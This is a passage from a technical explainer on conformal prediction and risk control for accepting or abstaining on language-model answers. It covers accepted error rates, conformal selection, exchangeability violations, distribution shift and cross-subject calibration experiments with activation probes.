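Split-conformal prediction sets also bound this share, but less efficiently, because right answers that get the set {incorrect} count toward α too. In the earlier example with 49 misses, conformal risk control would allow all 49 to be accepted wrong answers, so it would accept more answers overall.

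Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the rule with Gemini Pro, using several scores, including the number of extra sampled answers that agreed with the first. They compared it with a baseline that omits the added 1 and matches the observed loss to the target. On a set of scheduling puzzles, with a 10% target and answer probabilities as the score, the baseline's average test loss was 11.0% with ten calibration questions, compared with 9.2% for conformal risk control. With 3,200 calibration questions, the average losses were almost the same, at 8.2% and 8.4%.

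Their main guarantee holds on average. They also give versions that hold with high probability, which should be stricter, but one of these averaged between 11.0% and 11.5% with 300 calibration questions, depending on the score. The theory makes that very unlikely, so the implementation may have been faulty.

Results from individual calibration sets vary around the average, and the amount of variation depends on the size of the set. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) describes a method for removing doubtful claims from a model's answers. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share of fully factual outputs closely matched the target, but the share in individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

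Conformal abstention methods do not necessarily bound the error rate among accepted answers. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to adjust two conformal thresholds that separate single answers, sets of answers and abstentions. It targets 90% coverage but gives no such bound.

### Why the accepted error rate needs more care

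The accepted error rate is the number of wrong accepted answers divided by the number of accepted answers, and changing the threshold can change both. If raising the threshold slightly removes 20 right answers and no wrong ones, the rate rises from 18/300 (6.0%) to 18/280 (6.4%). A stricter threshold can therefore make the rate worse, so step 3 of the proof fails. Ordinary conformal risk control avoids this problem by bounding a loss averaged over all questions, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out.

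*LEC* (2025) avoids the division by using a different loss. An accepted wrong answer counts as 1 − α, an accepted right answer as −α and an abstention as 0. The expected loss is zero or less exactly when the accepted error rate is at most α. For the 300 accepted answers, 18 of them wrong, and α = 0.1, the total loss is 18 × 0.9 − 282 × 0.1 = −12. But when a higher threshold excludes a right answer, the loss for that question rises from −0.1 to 0, so the loss still isn't monotone. *LEC* nevertheless claims a finite-sample bound based on the conformal risk control argument. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses the same loss but notes that the finite-sample proof does not apply to it. It offers only an asymptotic guarantee, which holds in the limit as the calibration set grows.

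The stronger claim cannot be true in general, because the probe may be useless. If its scores are pure noise and the model is wrong half the time, any rule that ever accepts an answer has a 50% error rate among accepted answers. No such rule can therefore keep this rate below 10% for every distribution, even on average over calibration sets. *Learn then Test* avoids this problem because its guarantee can fail for a fraction δ of calibration sets. With a useless probe, it will usually certify no threshold.

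Other results from 2026 still bound the average loss, but with an extra term. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that, with a finite list of candidate thresholds, the expected loss can exceed the target by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows. It also proves that this excess cannot in general be eliminated without further assumptions. At realistic sizes, such as 600 calibration questions and 101 thresholds, Angelopoulos's formula for a general bounded loss allows an excess of nearly 10 percentage points.

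### Choosing the threshold by observed precision

The natural shortcut of using the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the accepted calibration answers are right has no finite-sample guarantee, for two reasons.

Requiring only that the observed error rate be at most 10% leaves no margin for chance. If a threshold accepts 300 calibration answers and its true error rate is 11%, the observed rate will be 10% or less for about one calibration set in three. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, 30 wrong answers among 300 would certify only that the error rate is below 13.3%.

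The rule also tends to pick a threshold above which the calibration set happens to contain few wrong answers, because it searches hundreds of thresholds for the lowest that meets the target. The useless probe is again the extreme case. In half of all calibration sets, the answer with the highest score happens to be right. For these sets, a threshold just below that score has an observed precision of 100%, so the rule always finds a usable threshold, and half of the answers it later accepts are wrong.

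The shortcut works better when the probe ranks answers well and the calibration set is large. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power*, choose the threshold in essentially this way, and prove that the error rate approaches the target as the data grow. Angelopoulos gives a finite-sample result that depends on how stable the threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking by which removing any one of the n + 1 examples moves the threshold. Then, on average over calibration sets,

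P(accepted and wrong) − α × P(accepted) ≤ 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

With 600 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.3 percentage points for each place the threshold moves. If the threshold moves five places on average and the system accepts half of all questions, the accepted error rate is at most 10% + 1.5%/0.5, or 13%. K tends to be small when the error rate falls clearly below the target as the threshold rises, and large when the error rate stays close to the target. A developer can estimate the average of K by resampling the calibration set, but the result is an estimate rather than a proved bound.

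Angelopoulos's stated corollary omits the division by the acceptance rate, and the useless probe shows why the division is needed. With that probe, the threshold is stable because it stays near the top of the ranking, and the right-hand side is small. But the system accepts so few questions that dividing by the acceptance rate makes the bound uninformative, as it should be when half of the accepted answers are wrong.

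### Choosing answers from a batch

If the developer has a batch of questions, conformal selection can bound the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong answers among those the system accepts, counted as zero when it accepts none. Jin and Candès introduced the method in 2023, and Qin and colleagues describe it in detail. The method needs no list of thresholds, because the batch determines how far down the ranking the system can accept answers.

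For right-or-wrong labels the procedure amounts to the following, leaving aside random tie-breaking:

1. For each answer in the batch, count the wrong calibration answers that score at least as high, add 1 and divide by the size of the whole calibration set plus 1. This is the p-value.
2. Sort the m p-values in the batch from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most α × k/m, and accept the first k answers.

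Steps 2 and 3 are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of testing many hypotheses together. Suppose 50 answers in a batch of 100 score above a threshold that 18 wrong calibration answers also exceed. The 50th smallest p-value is then at most 19/601, or about 0.032. With α = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.1 × 50/100 = 0.05, so the system accepts at least these 50 answers. In effect, the procedure estimates that a batch of 100 contains about 3.2 wrong answers above this threshold, or 6.3% of the 50, which is below the 10% target.

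This p-value divides by 601, whereas the p-value for the wrong-answer acceptance rate divides by 200. With a denominator of 200, the 50th p-value could be as high as 0.095 and fail the cutoff. Dividing by 601 accounts for how often the model was right in calibration, but the proof then requires the whole calibration set to be exchangeable with the batch, including the proportion of right and wrong answers.

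Earlier work on conformal alignment applied conformal selection to language models. Wang and colleagues object that this method must compare every new answer with the whole calibration set and that it rejects many right answers. In their experiments, COIN kept more right answers at the same target, but the two methods give different guarantees. COIN aims to certify a threshold for all later questions with high probability, while conformal selection bounds an average over calibration sets and batches. Conformal selection's decision on one question also depends on the others in its batch, so it suits a stack of documents better than a live conversation.

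The false discovery rate should also be interpreted alongside how often the system accepts any answers. With the useless probe and a model that is wrong half the time, half of the accepted answers are wrong on average. Conformal selection keeps the false discovery rate below 10% only by accepting nothing in at least four out of five batches.

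## Why the proof fails when test questions differ

All the bounds so far depend on the assumption that the calibration questions represent the ones users ask. The split-conformal proof uses this assumption only to show that the new question's nonconformity score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. If users ask harder questions than those in the calibration set, high ranks may become more likely, and the new score may be among the 451 smallest less than 90% of the time.

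### What replaces the uniform rank

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, show where the equal ranks come from. Imagine knowing all 501 examples but not which of them is the new question. The probability that the new question is a particular example z is

(total probability of the orderings that put z last) / (total probability of all orderings)

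Under exchangeability, every ordering of the 501 examples is equally probable, so each example has a 1/501 chance of being the new one. Without exchangeability, some examples are more likely than others to be the new one. Prinster and colleagues prove that a conformal guarantee is still possible for any joint distribution that has a density, if the method weights each example by its probability of being the new one. But the developer would have to know the density and sum it over 501! orderings, so the result is practical only in special cases where the calculation simplifies.

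A developer who keeps the ordinary threshold gets whatever coverage the users' questions happen to give. Let F_cal(t) be the probability that the true label of a calibration question has a nonconformity score of at most t, and let F_test(t) be the same probability for users' questions. Coverage for users is F_test(q̂). Calibration makes F_cal(q̂) about 90% but has no influence on F_test, so the loss is

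F_cal(q̂) − F_test(q̂)

If 90% of calibration questions and 78% of users' questions have scores below the threshold of 4.48, users lose 12 percentage points of coverage.

This loss is at most the largest gap between the two curves at any t, which statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. That distance is at most the total variation distance, d_TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Therefore

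coverage ≥ 1 − α − d_TV(calibration scores, test scores)

where "scores" means the nonconformity scores of the true labels. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, prove the sharper version with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Both versions assume that all the scores are independent and that the calibration scores share one distribution.

### A bound for any joint distribution

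Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop both assumptions. Their bound compares the data with a copy in which the new question has traded places with one calibration question. Write S for the list of 501 scores with the new question last, and Sⁱ for the list after the new question and question i trade places. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) × Σ d_TV(S, Sⁱ)

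where the sum runs over the n calibration questions. The proof keeps the counting argument and pays for the missing exchangeability with the distances. With 500 calibration questions and no ties, it runs as follows:

1. Coverage is the probability that the last score in S is among the 451 smallest.
2. The probability that the last score in Sⁱ is among the 451 smallest differs from this by at most d_TV(S, Sⁱ), by the definition of total variation.
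3. The last score in Sⁱ belongs to question i. Exactly 451 of the 501 questions have scores among the 451 smallest, so these probabilities average 451/501 over all 501 questions.
4. Coverage is therefore at least 451/501 minus the average distance.

If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the result reduces to the original theorem. But the bound can also be small when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable, because it involves only one swap at a time. Barber and colleagues give an example in which the chance of one label alternates slightly from one data point to the next, as when a model answers odd-numbered questions correctly 51% of the time and even-numbered ones 49% of the time. With enough questions, the pattern would be unmistakable, yet the bound limits the loss of coverage to 4 percentage points.

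For independent questions, d_TV(S, Sⁱ) is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the score distributions of question i and the new question. If d is 0.05 for every calibration question, the bound limits the loss of coverage to about 9.7 percentage points. The direct argument from the two curves gives a tighter limit of 5 points, but it applies only when the calibration scores all have the same distribution.

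The bound of Barber and colleagues can also be extremely loose. Paul and Kuchibhotla consider calibration scores that are fixed, evenly spaced numbers and a new score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 500 calibration scores at 0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.999, the threshold is 0.901 and coverage is 90.1%. But the total variation distance between a fixed number and a continuous distribution is always 1, so the bound guarantees only that coverage is at least zero.

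Barber and colleagues also tested how much coverage drops when exchangeability fails in practice. They predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states using two and a half years of records. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 85.2% of the values. When they shuffled the same records into random order, coverage was 89.9%, so the loss came from the order of the records, not from the prediction model or the size of the dataset.

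They give older records less weight when computing the threshold. With weights that shrank by 1% for each step into the past, coverage on the unshuffled records rose to 89.0%. The loss in coverage is then at most a weighted average of the distances. If the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation with each new record, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − 0.99), which is 2 percentage points for ε = 0.0001. A developer who keeps marking fresh answers could use such weights against gradual drift. The weights would not help if every calibration question were equally unlike the users' questions.

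### Why a developer can rarely compute the bound

The distances depend on the nonconformity score of the true label, which the developer can't compute for users' questions because nobody has marked the answers. The developer can run the probe on these questions and see how often the score exceeds 1.5, but not how many of those answers are wrong. Suppose 40% of users' questions score above 1.5 and 10% score below −1.5. The prediction set for each of these questions contains a single label, which may be wrong, so the developer knows only that the sets miss the true label for between 0% and 50% of users' questions. The developer could mark the answers to a random sample of users' questions, but could then estimate coverage directly or recalibrate on that sample, and would have little need for the bound.

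If the developer assumes that the relation between activations and correctness has not changed, they can compare activations instead of scores without needing labels. The total variation distance between two sets of activations is at least as large as the distance between any scores computed from them, so it gives a valid bound under that assumption. But Barber and colleagues point out that this distance can be extremely large for data with many dimensions. If a classifier can distinguish user questions from calibration questions using the 4,096 numbers, the distance is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

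Even a developer who knew the exact total variation distance between the two distributions of nonconformity scores would learn little about coverage at one particular threshold. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, object that total variation doesn't depend on where two distributions differ. If 30% of the true labels moved from a nonconformity score of 0.1 to one of 0.5, the distance could be 0.3, but no label would cross the threshold of 4.48 and coverage would not change. Xu, Xie and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far the scores move. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same distance to bound the coverage gap averaged over all values of α. This average can be small even when the gap is large at the value the developer chose. For example,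 an average of about 0.7 points is compatible with a gap of 12 points at α = 0.1.

All these bounds limit how far a shift can lower coverage, but they don't predict whether coverage will fall. A shift can also leave coverage unchanged or raise it. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can determine in advance whether coverage will be too high or too low.

### Two groups of questions

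A small example shows how the direction depends on the mix of questions. Suppose that, at a threshold the developer has already fixed, the prediction set misses the true label for 4% of the questions in group A and 28% of those in group B. Three quarters of the calibration questions come from group A, so the overall miss rate is

0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 28% = 10%

which meets the target. In split-conformal prediction, as *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) points out, too much coverage in one region must balance too little in another. The balance holds only for the calibration mix. If three quarters of users' questions come from group B, the miss rate is

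0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 28% = 22%

and coverage is 78%. Nothing about either group has changed. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain with a similar example, the group with low nonconformity scores is over-represented in the calibration set, which makes the threshold too low for the users' mix.

The loss of 12 points is the change in group B's share, 50 points, times the difference between the groups' miss rates, 24 points. If both groups had the same miss rate, changing the mix would not affect coverage. If 95% of users' questions came from group A, the miss rate would fall to 5.2%. The total variation bound is much looser. Half of the probability moves from one group to the other, so the total variation distance between the calibration and test questions is 0.5. The direct version of the bound therefore allows a loss of 50 points, and Barber and colleagues' version allows 75.

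Now suppose that group B's own miss rate also rises, from 28% to 40%. The overall rate becomes

0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 40% = 31%

Covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, raises the miss rate from 10% to 22%. Conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift, raises it further to 31% because the same kind of input now has different labels. Xu and colleagues separate the two effects in the same way for numerical predictions, by imagining an intermediate population with the test inputs and the old relation between inputs and labels. Here, that is the population with the 22% miss rate.

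A developer can measure the mix of users' questions without marking any answers, and can then correct the loss from covariate shift by giving group B's calibration questions more weight. But the developer can't detect the rise from 28% to 40% until someone marks new answers from group B.

### Covariate and conditional shift in activations

The probe's input is an activation, so under covariate shift some activations become more common and others rarer, but an answer with a given activation is as likely to be right as before. For example, users may ask about medicine more often than the calibration set would suggest. If the developer has enough medical questions with similar activations, they can still use them to estimate how often the model is right.

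Under conditional shift, the model's chance of being right for a given activation differs between calibration and test. This can happen when a fact changes. Before an election, a model correctly names a country's prime minister. After the election, the same prompt produces the same activation, score and answer, but the answer is now wrong. No method that uses only activations can detect this. Conditional shift can also occur because an activation from one layer and one token omits part of what determines the answer. Later layers also use information from other tokens, so two kinds of question could produce similar activations at the probed layer and token but differ in how often the model gets them right.

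A linear probe discards much more, since it reduces the 4,096 numbers to one, so covariate shift in the activations can become conditional shift in the score. Suppose a score of 2.2 is equally common in groups A and B, but answers with this score are right 95% of the time in group A and 70% of the time in group B. Then 89% of the answers that score 2.2 are right in the calibration mix, compared with 76% in the users' mix. If an activation identifies the group, answers with that activation are as likely to be right as before, but the score does not identify the group. A developer who looked only at scores would find 2.2 as common as before and have no reason to suspect a problem.

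Reducing the activation to a score can also remove a shift. Suppose every user opens with a greeting that the calibration questions lack, and it moves the activation in a direction perpendicular to the probe's weights w. A classifier could then separate users' questions from calibration questions perfectly, but the score w · h and every decision would be unchanged. If the greeting also had no effect on whether the model answers correctly, coverage would stay at 90%. Barber and colleagues make the same point about prediction models that ignore the features in which the drift occurs, which is why they state their bound in terms of scores.

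Whether a change counts as covariate shift thus depends on whether the developer conditions on the score or the full activation. The activation is more likely to capture what makes a question hard, so it is more plausible to assume that its relation to correctness is unchanged. But fewer calibration questions will have activations close to that of a user's question. If none do, the calibration data contain no evidence about whether the relation still holds.

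### Some guarantees break sooner than others

A change in the test questions can invalidate one guarantee while another still holds. For example, the earlier system accepts 5% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. Users might start asking harder questions, so that the model's accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, while the score distributions for wrong answers and for right answers each stay the same.

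| Rate | Accuracy 60% | Accuracy 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the system accepts | 5% | 5% |
| All questions that lead to an accepted wrong answer | 2% | 4% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 6% | 29% |

This kind of change is called label shift. A threshold set on wrong answers alone keeps its guarantee under label shift. More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if coverage holds separately for each label, it holds under any label shift. However, label shift can still change the accepted error rate.

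The chance that an answer with a given score is right also changes with overall accuracy. Suppose that, at 60% accuracy, answers with a certain score are right 90% of the time. Their odds of being right are 9 to 1, six times the overall odds of 1.5 to 1. If accuracy falls to 20% and the factor of six still holds, the overall odds are 0.25 to 1 and the odds at this score are 1.5 to 1, so only 60% of the answers with this score are right.

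Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, works out the corresponding damage to conformal selection, the method that accepts answers from a batch. Let p be the share of wrong answers in the calibration population and r their share in the test population. If wrong answers have the same score distribution in both, the worst false discovery rate in large samples is

r × min(1, α/p)

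If 20% of the calibration answers and 80% of the test answers are wrong, the false discovery rate at α = 0.1 can approach 40%. In the earlier example with 600 calibration questions, about a third of the answers were wrong, so a test batch with 80% wrong answers could have a false discovery rate of about 24%.

Using p-values based on wrong calibration answers alone avoids this problem, but with few such answers the method may be unable to accept anything. The guarantee also still requires wrong answers to score as they did in calibration. Choi constructs worst cases in which a small share of wrong answers with unusually high scores drives the false discovery rate towards 100% in large batches. The share needed is inversely proportional to the number of wrong calibration answers. For a probe, errors that the model itself endorses are a clear risk, since Lu found that they tend to score higher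 than right answers that the model rejects. A topic with more such errors would raise the wrong-answer acceptance rate even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

### Breaches that need no new topic

Exchangeability can fail even if users ask about the same subjects as the calibration set. Reading-comprehension datasets, for example, often contain several questions about one passage. Suppose 500 calibration questions cover 50 passages, with ten questions each, and all questions about a passage have the same nonconformity score. The threshold then depends on only 50 distinct scores. For questions about new passages, average coverage is still about 90%, but its standard deviation across calibration sets rises from 1.3 to about 4 percentage points. With five passages of 100 questions each, average coverage falls to 83%.

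Bounds that hold with high probability are affected more, because they assume the answers are independent. In the earlier example, 18 wrong answers among 300 certified an error rate of at most 8.8%. If the 300 answers came from 30 passages and were all right or all wrong within each passage, they would count as only 30 independent observations. Two errors among 30 is about the same observed rate, but the bound rises to 19.5%. A random split of the pool will not reveal the problem, because it puts questions about the same passages in both the calibration and test sets, while users ask about new passages.

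Sampling several answers to the same question also makes the examples dependent. A developer who samples ten answers to each of 500 questions has 5,000 labelled answers but only 500 questions. If the probe scores the question before the model answers, all ten examples for that question have the same score. Choosing one answer per question at random avoids this dependence.

Reusing the calibration set to pick the probe's layer can also lower coverage. Suppose all 32 layers are equally good, their scores are independent, and the developer keeps the layer with the lowest threshold. With 500 calibration questions, expected coverage falls from 90% to about 87%, because the lowest threshold usually comes from the layer on which the calibration questions happened to look easiest. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the actual drop would probably be smaller. *Uncertainty-Aware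 Transformers* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to the internal states of language models, fixes the layer before using it for training, calibration and testing.

Coverage can also fall if developers drop calibration questions that look ambiguous or unfair. If they remove the 25 with the highest nonconformity scores, 475 remain and the procedure takes the 429th smallest score as the threshold. Coverage on unfiltered questions is then 429/501, or 85.6%. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* likewise warns against filtering the calibration set by whether the model was right. Calibrating on wrong answers alone is legitimate when the guarantee concerns only wrong answers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists benchmarks whose creators hand-picked difficult items among the practical ways to violate exchangeability.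 Calibrating on such items may instead produce a stricter threshold than ordinary users need, and the system would then abstain too often.

Sometimes the calibration examples are simply the ones whose labels are easy to get. Barber and colleagues simulated an election night on which some counties report before others. They used 1,119 counties in the US Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in the other 1,957. Ordinary conformal prediction covered the true change in 74.3% of them, against a target of 90%. A developer who calibrates on short-answer questions because a program can mark them makes a similar split.

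Changing the system after calibration can reduce coverage as much as changing the questions. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained models fixed. They varied only the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, average coverage across eight small models was 90.2% when calibration and test settings matched and 63.9% when they differed. On a set of commands for mobile phones, however, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, and on another dataset, coverage rose above the target for some models.

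Doula and Mühlhäuser used the models' answer probabilities instead of a probe, and these depend directly on the temperature. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, it gives them about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. When the less probable option is the right one, its nonconformity score rises from 0.80 to 0.94, which could take it over the threshold. A probe that scores only the question would be less affected, because temperature does not change the activation, only the model's answer and hence the label. Lower precision, a new system prompt or a model update does change the activations. If the possible settings are known, the developer can calibrate in each one and use the largest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that coverage then holds in every setting, though the prediction sets are larger.

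Finally, users choose which questions to ask the system. If they already know most of the answers in group A, they will ask mainly about group B, and the miss rate can rise from 10% to 22% even though the calibration set was a fair sample of the questions that occur to them. This is covariate shift if the activation captures everything about the user's choice that bears on correctness. It is conditional shift if users know something that the activation does not reflect, such as a recent change in the facts.

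Users also react to the system's decisions. When the system abstains, a user may reword the question and try again. If the system accepts 5% of wrong answers and five attempts at the same question were independent, the chance that it would accept a wrong answer at some point would be 23%. The true figure should be lower because different wordings probably get similar scores, but the 5% bound still applies only to a single attempt, not to a user who keeps trying until an answer is accepted.

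## Experiments that calibrate in one domain and test in another

A few research groups have deliberately mismatched calibration and test questions, usually by subject, and measured how far the miss rate (the share of questions whose prediction set contains no correct answer) moves from its target. The total variation bound only limits how far the miss rate can rise above its target, so these experiments are the main evidence of how far it tends to rise.

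### Calibrating on psychology and testing on mathematics

*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calibrated on one of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and tested on each of the others. Its prediction sets contain answer options, such as B or F, instead of the labels "correct" and "incorrect". The candidates are the options that Llama-3.1-8B chooses when it answers the same question many times. If it never chooses the right option, no threshold can put that option in the set. This happened for about 27% of questions in the worst subject, so *SConU* set the target miss rate at 28%.

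When the threshold was calibrated on psychology, the miss rate exceeded 28% in most of the other 13 subjects and reached 83% in mathematics, probably because psychology is easier for the model and the resulting threshold is too strict for mathematics. With calibration on psychology or biology, prediction sets in other subjects contained fewer than one option on average, which means many were empty.

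Wang, Wang and colleagues also report violations when the calibration and test questions come from the same subject, but the ones they tabulate are tiny. For health questions with a 10% target, for example, Qwen-2-7B's average miss rate over 100 random splits was 10.2%, an excess that chance could explain.

SConU's remedy is to refuse some test questions. For each new question, it measures the entropy of the model's answers, which is high when the answers vary, and computes a conformal p-value from the number of calibration questions with entropy at least as high. If the p-value is very small, the system declines to answer. With each option's frequency among the sampled answers as the score, the miss rate in mathematics was 15% among the questions that passed this filter. A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question toward the p-value only if that question's prediction set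 contains the right answer.

The filter depends on the model's uncertainty and not on whether its answers are right. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is low and the question passes.

### A score from hidden states without a trained probe

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, followed the same protocol with a new nonconformity score. They left the conformal procedure unchanged. For a multiple-choice question, they compute the score as follows:

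1. Ask the model the question 50 times and list the options it chooses.
2. At every layer, pass the hidden state through the model's output layer, which normally converts only the final hidden state into next-token probabilities. This gives a probability for the chosen option at each layer.
3. Do the same without the question in the prompt. The layer's information is the logarithm of the probability with the question minus the logarithm of the probability without it.
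4. Add up the information over all layers.
5. Rescale the totals within each question so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
6. Average the rescaled total with the share of the 50 samples that chose the option. The nonconformity score is one minus this average.

Suppose the model chooses C 30 times, F 15 times and A 5 times. At one layer, the probability of C is 0.40 with the question and 0.10 without it, so the layer adds ln 0.40 − ln 0.10, or 1.39, to C's total. If the totals over all layers are 20 for C, 12 for F and 10 for A, rescaling them to between 0 and 1 gives 1, 0.2 and 0. Averaging these with the frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.80, 0.25 and 0.05, and subtracting each average from 1 gives nonconformity scores of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.8, the prediction set would be {C, F}.

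The method uses only the language model's own weights and needs correctness labels only for calibration. Because it doesn't train a probe, it can't overfit to the subject of a probe's training set, but its results are also only indirect evidence about trained probes.

The rescaling keeps scores in the same range for every subject, which may help a threshold carry over from one subject to another. But if all 50 samples are the same one-token answer, the highest and lowest totals are equal, and the formula sets the rescaled value to 0. The unanimous answer then averages only 0.5, well below the 0.80 for C in the example, although unanimity normally suggests that an answer is more reliable.

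### Fewer misses, but against what target?

When the calibration and test questions came from the same pool, the miss rates stayed below their targets. On MMLU-Pro, Wang, Kuang and colleagues report these averages over five language models:

| Target | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 16.9% |
| 30% | 23.7% |

Tied scores may explain why the rates fell below the targets. The frequencies come in steps of one fiftieth, and every unanimous answer gets the same score.

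When calibration and test questions came from different subjects, SConU-Pro averaged a miss rate of 14.4% and 2.17 options per set, compared with 11.9% and 1.80 for the layer-wise score. The layer-wise score did better on both measures for all five models. The best result came from Qwen-2.5-14B, with a miss rate of 11.0% and 1.68 options per set.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues do not state the target for these averages. SConU used 28%, and they plot cross-subject results for the two methods at 10%, 20% and 30%. Both methods' average miss rates would be too high for a 10% target but would meet a target of 20% or more.

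An average miss rate below the target could still include serious failures. Calibrating on an easy subject and testing on a hard one produces too many misses, while the reverse produces too few, and the two partly cancel in the average. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects form 182 ordered pairs. If 30 of these pairs had a miss rate of 40% and the other 152 averaged 6.4%, the overall average would be 11.9%. Wang, Kuang and colleagues say that most pairs improved on SConU-Pro, and that set sizes fell most in hard transfers involving mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering. But they compare the methods only with each other, so their discussion does not identify which pairs exceeded the target. The clearest documented failures are still those from psychology in the SConU experiment.

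The two miss rates in this comparison may also cover different questions, because SConU-Pro normally leaves some questions unanswered and Wang, Kuang and colleagues do not report how many it left unanswered here. They also gave the hidden-state information and the answer frequency equal weight throughout, so it is unclear how much the hidden states contribute.

The new score also helped when there was no deliberate mismatch. On TriviaQA, with a 30% target, it reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's miss rate from 21.5% to 19.2% and the average set size from 2.30 to 1.98. On CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), the sets shrank by a similar amount, but the miss rate rose slightly, from 22.3% to 22.6%. The gain across subjects may therefore come from ranking answers better in general rather than from any special resistance to shift.

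Wang, Kuang and colleagues say they do not claim to "restore formal validity under domain shift". Their theorem still requires exchangeability, and a lower miss rate on these subjects does not bound the miss rate for another pair of subjects.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A threshold can fail in a new subject because the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. It can also fail when the score separates them as well as before, but around a different value. In this invented example, a developer sets a threshold of 1.5 on geography questions and keeps it for medicine and law:

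| Subject | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers | Accepted at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 6 right, 0 wrong |
| Medicine | 4.0, 3.6, 3.2, 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 | 2.2, 1.9, 1.4, 1.1 | 6 right, 2 wrong |
| Law | 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.2, −0.1, −0.6, −0.9 | 2 right, 0 wrong |

Within each subject, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1 in all three. But the medical scores are one point higher than the geography scores, and the legal scores are one point lower. The old threshold accepts too many medical answers, so a quarter of those it accepts are wrong, and it rejects most of the right legal answers. A threshold of 2.4 would separate right from wrong answers perfectly in medicine, and 0.4 would do so in law.

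A linear probe can easily behave like this. If medical wording adds the same vector δ to every activation, the mean-difference score becomes

s(h + δ) = s(h) + (δ · w) / ‖w‖

Every score moves by the same amount, so the ranking within medicine stays the same. A researcher who reported only AUROC for each subject would miss the shift.

The shift damages the ranking when subjects are mixed. Pooling the medical and legal answers gives an AUROC of 0.81 because several wrong medical answers score higher than correct legal ones, so no single threshold works well for both subjects.

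Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, did an early study of when a question-answering system should abstain. They trained BERT, a small language model, to pick out answers from Wikipedia passages in the SQuAD dataset, and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. Answers that the model gave a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. A threshold on this probability therefore accepted too many answers from the other dataset in each mixture.

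"Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift" describes a second classifier that predicts whether a question-answering model's answer is right from the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. Half of its training data came from SQuAD and half from a second dataset, different from the unfamiliar one in the test. When 80% of accepted answers had to be correct, this classifier could accept answers to 56.1% of questions, compared with 48.2% using the model's own probability and 53.7% using a classifier trained only on SQuAD. A perfect ranking would have accepted 74.9%. The advantage almost disappeared when the test questions all came from one source, as one would expect if the main problem was that scores from different datasets were not comparable.

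BERT selected a span of text from a passage, while current models write their own answers, which researchers can score from activations as well as output probabilities. Kamath and colleagues chose the threshold for 80% accuracy using the labels of the test questions, so their percentages measure how well a score could work with the right threshold. The newer conformal experiments fix the threshold on calibration questions before counting the errors, which is closer to what a developer has to do.

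### Old thresholds on new models and videos

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested one fixed probe on responses from six language models, measuring both its ranking and its results at a fixed threshold of 0.5. A separate language model reads each finished response together with the documents it should be based on. The probe uses that model's activations to estimate the probability that the response contains something the documents do not support.

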